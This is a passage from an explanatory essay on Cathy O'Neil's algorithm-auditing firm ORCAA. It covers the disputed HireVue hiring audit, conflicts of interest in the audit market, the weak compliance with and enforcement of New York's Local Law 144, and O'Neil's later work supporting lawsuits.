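On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that, according to the audit, "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's original wording was "The assessments", meaning the ready-made tests in the one use it examined. The release mentioned early-career applicants but called them a "representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative and that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one.

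HireVue announced in the same release that it had removed facial analysis from new tests early in 2020. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Kahn (2021) reported the two announcements together, but the audit did not cause the removal, which HireVue had begun before ORCAA started work. Kahn thought HireVue seemed sincere and called it a pioneer, and he pointed out that the alternative is human hiring, which is often close to arbitrary. Only about 20 percent of HireVue's customers used the automated scoring at the time.

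Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, was much harsher. In a Fast Company article that VentureBeat quoted, he accused HireVue of wanting "favorable press" more than honest self-examination. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he objected that ORCAA had relied on HireVue's documents and on conversations, without analyzing its data or testing its models. He wrote that the audit left out the tests most likely to be biased, and suggested that under proper standards the work might count only as a case study or review.

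Engler contrasted it with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, some chosen at random, along with source code and representative data, and stress-tested the code with made-up data. They did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would examine, and they kept the right to publish. Pymetrics paid them too, but through a grant they received before the results, and they had other income, whereas ORCAA depends on its clients' fees. Even the Northeastern audit did not disclose specific bias figures for the finished models.

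Other auditors mostly blamed HireVue. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, said HireVue had turned "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral" and was undermining the whole field's legitimacy. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, complained that anyone could call anything an audit. She said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review her audits before publication.

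HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had misrepresented the audit. HireVue told The Markup that the release had named the specific scenario and that the report was public, though readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it. Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. If she is right, ORCAA could have tested the models and chose not to. O'Neil said she could not comment, so only HireVue's side is public.

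Appel blamed the lack of legal requirements and proposed requiring companies to disclose audits as they do financial statements. Such a rule would have helped, but its absence doesn't excuse the wording of the report. ORCAA was candid about most of the limits that Engler criticized, but it also wrote that the tests "work as advertised" and that it had found no operational risks for clients. That is a strong verdict from auditors who had not tested the models themselves, and HireVue exaggerated it.

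Companies also have a reason to avoid a more thorough audit. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers turn her down because the company would lose "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix. She called this the most common reason she doesn't get a job.

### A fair test can still be useless

None of this shows whether HireVue's tests pick good employees. Fairness between groups is separate from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A coin toss would pass men and women at nearly equal rates, with an adverse impact ratio close to 1, but it would give an employer no information about the candidates.

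ORCAA considered validity only in a narrow sense. It concluded that HireVue's algorithms accurately predicted the scores applicants would have received from trained human reviewers or on psychometric tests. But reviewers can be wrong about who will do a job well, and an algorithm that imitates them will repeat their mistakes. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that HireVue hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to evaluate validity. HireVue announced that this audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of its tests.

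O'Neil's best-known example is Washington's teacher scores. Her main complaint was that they were close to random, and random scores would satisfy the four-fifths rule. An audit using the Ethical Matrix would probably have found the problem, because any teacher the auditors interviewed could have told them that the scores made no sense.

### Language models and false security

O'Neil insists on auditing one use at a time, which is harder with language models because people use them for almost anything. She conceded in her OECD note that ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed are "not auditable, at least not comprehensively". She advises picking a group and a serious harm, such as teenagers and eating disorders, investigating that pair, and then moving on to the next. In the MIT Sloan article, she and her co-authors recommend starting with the highest-stakes uses.

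This works well when an organization deploys a model for a stated purpose. O'Neil's Senate statement describes a chatbot on an eating disorder charity's website that gave visitors diet and weight-loss advice. An auditor who had asked people with eating disorders what they feared would very likely have thought to test for that. It works less well for a general chatbot, because users keep finding new purposes for it and auditors can examine only the ones they have thought of.

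In May 2026, on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed where audits improve outcomes and where they risk creating a false sense of security. O'Neil argued that auditing cannot be reduced to a checklist. Two months later she told SuperDataScience that some of her competitors will write "whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that they charge little because the work is easy. She wants the law to make auditors publish their methods, including their code, even when the results stay private. ORCAA itself only partly meets this standard, since it has published the reasoning behind Explainable Fairness but advertises its bias-testing platform as proprietary.

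## Did laws and an audit industry follow, and do they work?

O'Neil founded ORCAA in October 2016, a month after her book came out. Discrimination law already covered hiring, and she expected companies to be worried enough about lawsuits to pay an auditor to check their algorithms. She also hoped to set better standards than the rating agencies had before the 2008 crash. She told the SuperDataScience Podcast that she soon realized most companies weren't worried.

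Early on, O'Neil warned executives at Optum, a large health services company, that their algorithms might be racist, given the history of poor medical care for Black Americans. They told her they would not pay her to help them think about it. O'Neil is the only source for this meeting. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who were outside researchers, showed that an Optum algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care underestimated how sick Black patients were. It predicted medical spending rather than illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. O'Neil's warning had been general, and she had not found this particular flaw.

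Other companies' lawyers turned her down to preserve deniability. She told The Markup in 2021 that they did not want to be "the next cigarette company". Their fear is rational because, although a company can be liable for a discriminatory hiring test without knowing that it discriminates, an audit report in its files would make a plaintiff's case much easier.

### A market without standards

In 2021 the auditor Rumman Chowdhury told The Markup that only about 10 to 20 reputable firms offered reviews of algorithms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) listed 438 people and 189 organizations involved in audits, but that count included regulators, academics and campaigners. The paper draws on interviews with leading figures, including O'Neil, and a survey of 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an audit.

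The auditors in the survey named companies' unwillingness and cost as their two biggest obstacles, which supports O'Neil's account. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Just 7 percent used a standardized framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, only seven supplied documentation and four linked to results.

Nine of the study's respondents named O'Neil as a "best in class" auditor, more than named anyone else. This is good evidence of her standing in the field, although Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the study, is also an affiliate of ORCAA. Everyone named by several respondents had published at least one audit. The study's example for O'Neil is the HireVue audit, which critics had attacked for not testing the company's models.

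Large firms entered the market too. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) includes the "big four" accounting firms among those selling audits as a service, and Deloitte's AI ethics lead in Britain was among those interviewed in 2022. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Accounting firms know how to run an audit, but the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to clear precedents in other industries for auditors being compromised by this arrangement. The rating agencies had the same conflict of interest, and so does ORCAA when a company hires it.

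### Her part in policy

O'Neil's best-documented work on federal policy is her statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023. In it, she fitted ORCAA's methods to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, under which organizations map, measure and manage the risks of their systems. Organizations would use the Ethical Matrix to map risks, Explainable Fairness to measure differences between groups, and a cockpit to help manage risks. In 2026, however, she said that federal regulation was at a standstill.

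In May 2025 a California Assembly committee received the slides *Algorithm Audits*, which present ORCAA's framework with Meta's housing-ads settlement as the case study. Lawmakers therefore had access to O'Neil's method, but nothing in the slides connects them to a particular bill.

O'Neil came closest to rule-making in insurance, where ORCAA has worked for regulators in Colorado and Washington, DC. In 2021 Colorado passed SB 169, a law against unfair discrimination arising from insurers' use of big data and predictive algorithms. The state's insurance division later drafted rules setting out the statistical tests insurers would have to pass. Helping a regulator develop such tests influences policy more directly than testifying does. But when O'Neil described the law and the draft rules to the Senate, she did not claim a part in either, and it is unclear how much of the tests came from ORCAA.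 Her work for the regulator also doesn't show that she inspired the law.

There is no good evidence that O'Neil influenced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that Democrats introduced in 2019 to make companies audit their algorithms and fix any bias. The Markup reported that Mutale Nkonde, the founder of AI For the People, was on a team of technologists that helped draft it. Congress never voted on that version.

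New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. *Null Compliance* (2024) traces it to the city's earlier attempts to make its own algorithms more transparent and to a bill that council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored in 2020, and does not mention O'Neil in that history. O'Neil mentioned the law to the Senate as a response to failures of AI but did not claim credit for it.

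### What New York requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which compares its selection rate with that of the most selected group, as in HireVue's checks. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group scoring above the median. This is a poor measure for an employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still use the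 tool under this law.

O'Neil told researchers in 2022 that she was afraid the law would define an audit and that "then it'll be too narrow". New York's definition leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't require checking whether the tool picks good employees.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people's decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring.

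### How many employers complied

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

The rest may not have been breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

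The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market break that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two low ratios. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because a year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, while publishing a bad result could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

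For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 2.3 percent of all ratios. The reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios are scattered at random at that rate, about half of such reports will have at least one. Some low ratios will also occur by chance, especially in small groups, so a single one is weak evidence against a tool.

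Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selects *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants are unidentified. If all of the unidentified applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

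$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected all of them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30 percent, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected all of them, the women's rate is 63 percent, higher than the men's 50 percent.

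On this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the identified ones, the figure was 28 percent. That figure is more realistic, but it is still high for audits that are supposed to show job seekers whether a tool is fair.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows test data when real data are scarce, and one auditor used a random number function to generate fake applicants' scores, which gave no information about the product. Employers may also pool data from several users of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results in audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

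The law created business for auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16 percent. ORCAA also advertises these audits, with a sample report for an invented company, but was not among the three most common auditors.

### Why enforcement failed

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called its 311 hotline to complain, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

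The city had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city had taken all 32 from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more help from its own technology office. But it said there was no evidence of widespread violations, cited limited resources, and refused to set up a process for finding violators that no one has complained about. The main weakness therefore remains, because a job seeker who doesn't know that an algorithm rejected her has no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt expect tougher enforcement,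 although they work for DCI, which would profit from it.

Mortgage lending has a stronger system. Since 1990, federal law has required most mortgage lenders to report their applications, including the applicant's race and sex and the lender's decision. Bank examiners have used these reports to look for discrimination. They get the data even if the lender sees no problem and no rejected borrower has complained. But even this system depends on politics. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent.

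### The laws of 2026

O'Neil was nevertheless hopeful in her 2026 interview with the SuperDataScience Podcast. She said that Illinois had passed a law that week requiring audits, that Connecticut had recently passed one, and that many of these laws would take effect in 2027. She had also just urged people in Massachusetts who were thinking of writing an audit law to make its language strong.

The Connecticut law is probably SB5, whose employment rules take effect on October 1, 2027. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers will have to tell applicants and workers that they use an automated tool, what it is for and which personal data it analyzes. The rules do not require bias audits. Legislators also dropped an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for an unfavorable decision. Such an explanation would have helped people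 like the teachers in O'Neil's book.

However, SB5 lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias in discrimination claims. That could make audits more attractive to the lawyers who used to turn O'Neil away, because a record of testing might help a client's defense.

It is less clear which Illinois law she meant. The state's best-known law on AI in hiring, HB 3773, had already been in force since January 2026. It bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and requires employers to notify workers, but it does not require an audit. In June, the state postponed the detailed rules on notices.

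New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may help, but the Comptroller had already identified the changes needed most urgently.

People in a separate movement want outside audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the institute AVERI to promote them. These audits mostly examine whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether its developer's safeguards work, while O'Neil starts with a particular use of an algorithm and the people it might harm. AVERI is not known to have credited her as an influence, and the idea of independent inspection is much older than her book.

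### From clients to lawsuits

O'Neil said her private clients disappeared after Trump's reelection. Her explanation is plausible because they had usually come to ORCAA out of fear of regulators or lawsuits. However, she gave no figures and also complained of cheaper competitors. Federal agencies stopped working with ORCAA too, but state attorneys general and law firms kept hiring it.

Around the same time, a representative of TikTok asked O'Neil for the third time to help defend the company against claims that it had harmed young women. She refused because she believed the claims, and realized she would rather work for the other side. But people who have been harmed can rarely afford her. In 2025 she started OCEAN, a nonprofit that offers data analysis to their lawyers. It has worked with Meetali Jain, who represents parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. O'Neil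 has also testified in a lawsuit that accuses an education company of taking students' data and scoring the students without their parents' permission.

Her main argument for this work is that algorithms do statistical harm, which is much easier to prove for a group than for one person. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally qualified, and a hiring tool passes 500 of the men but only 400 of the women. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the women as a group could show that about 100 of them lost out because of the tool's bias. But the tool rejected 600 women in total, so each has only about a one in six chance of being among those 100, and none could show that she was probably a victim.

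To prove this, the lawyers need the company's data, which a court can order it to hand over. O'Neil learned how useful such data is before she founded ORCAA, when the Illinois Attorney General hired her for a case against a payday lender. The lender made its customers buy an insurance product that the state considered fake. Its employees claimed under oath to have forgotten how the business worked, but O'Neil had all the data and could use it to reconstruct what they had done.

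O'Neil found that the insurance was never used and that it raised the effective interest rate above 500 percent a year, in a state where she put the legal limit at about 36 percent. In a hypothetical case, a $100 loan for one month at 36 percent a year costs $3 in interest. If the borrower also has to buy $40 of worthless insurance, the loan costs $43 for the month, or 516 percent a year without compounding. O'Neil graphed the real figures for the judge, the company settled, and she helped work out how much it owed its customers.

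This is her account of her own case, but it shows what an auditor can do with data that a company cannot withhold. In the HireVue audit, by contrast, ORCAA relied on the company's account of its repairs. But lawsuits usually come after people have been hurt, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. O'Neil was frustrated that her measure of harm went unused once the Illinois case ended. She thought every lender should have to publish it each quarter, and she founded ORCAA partly to persuade regulators to demand such figures routinely.

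O'Neil now puts more faith in juries than in legislatures. She pointed to a 2026 verdict against social media companies over a girl's anxiety and depression, which she said was possible because lobbyists had not got to the jury. OCEAN still needs a source of income. O'Neil said it was easy to find lawyers who wanted free help, but hard to get foundations to pay for it.
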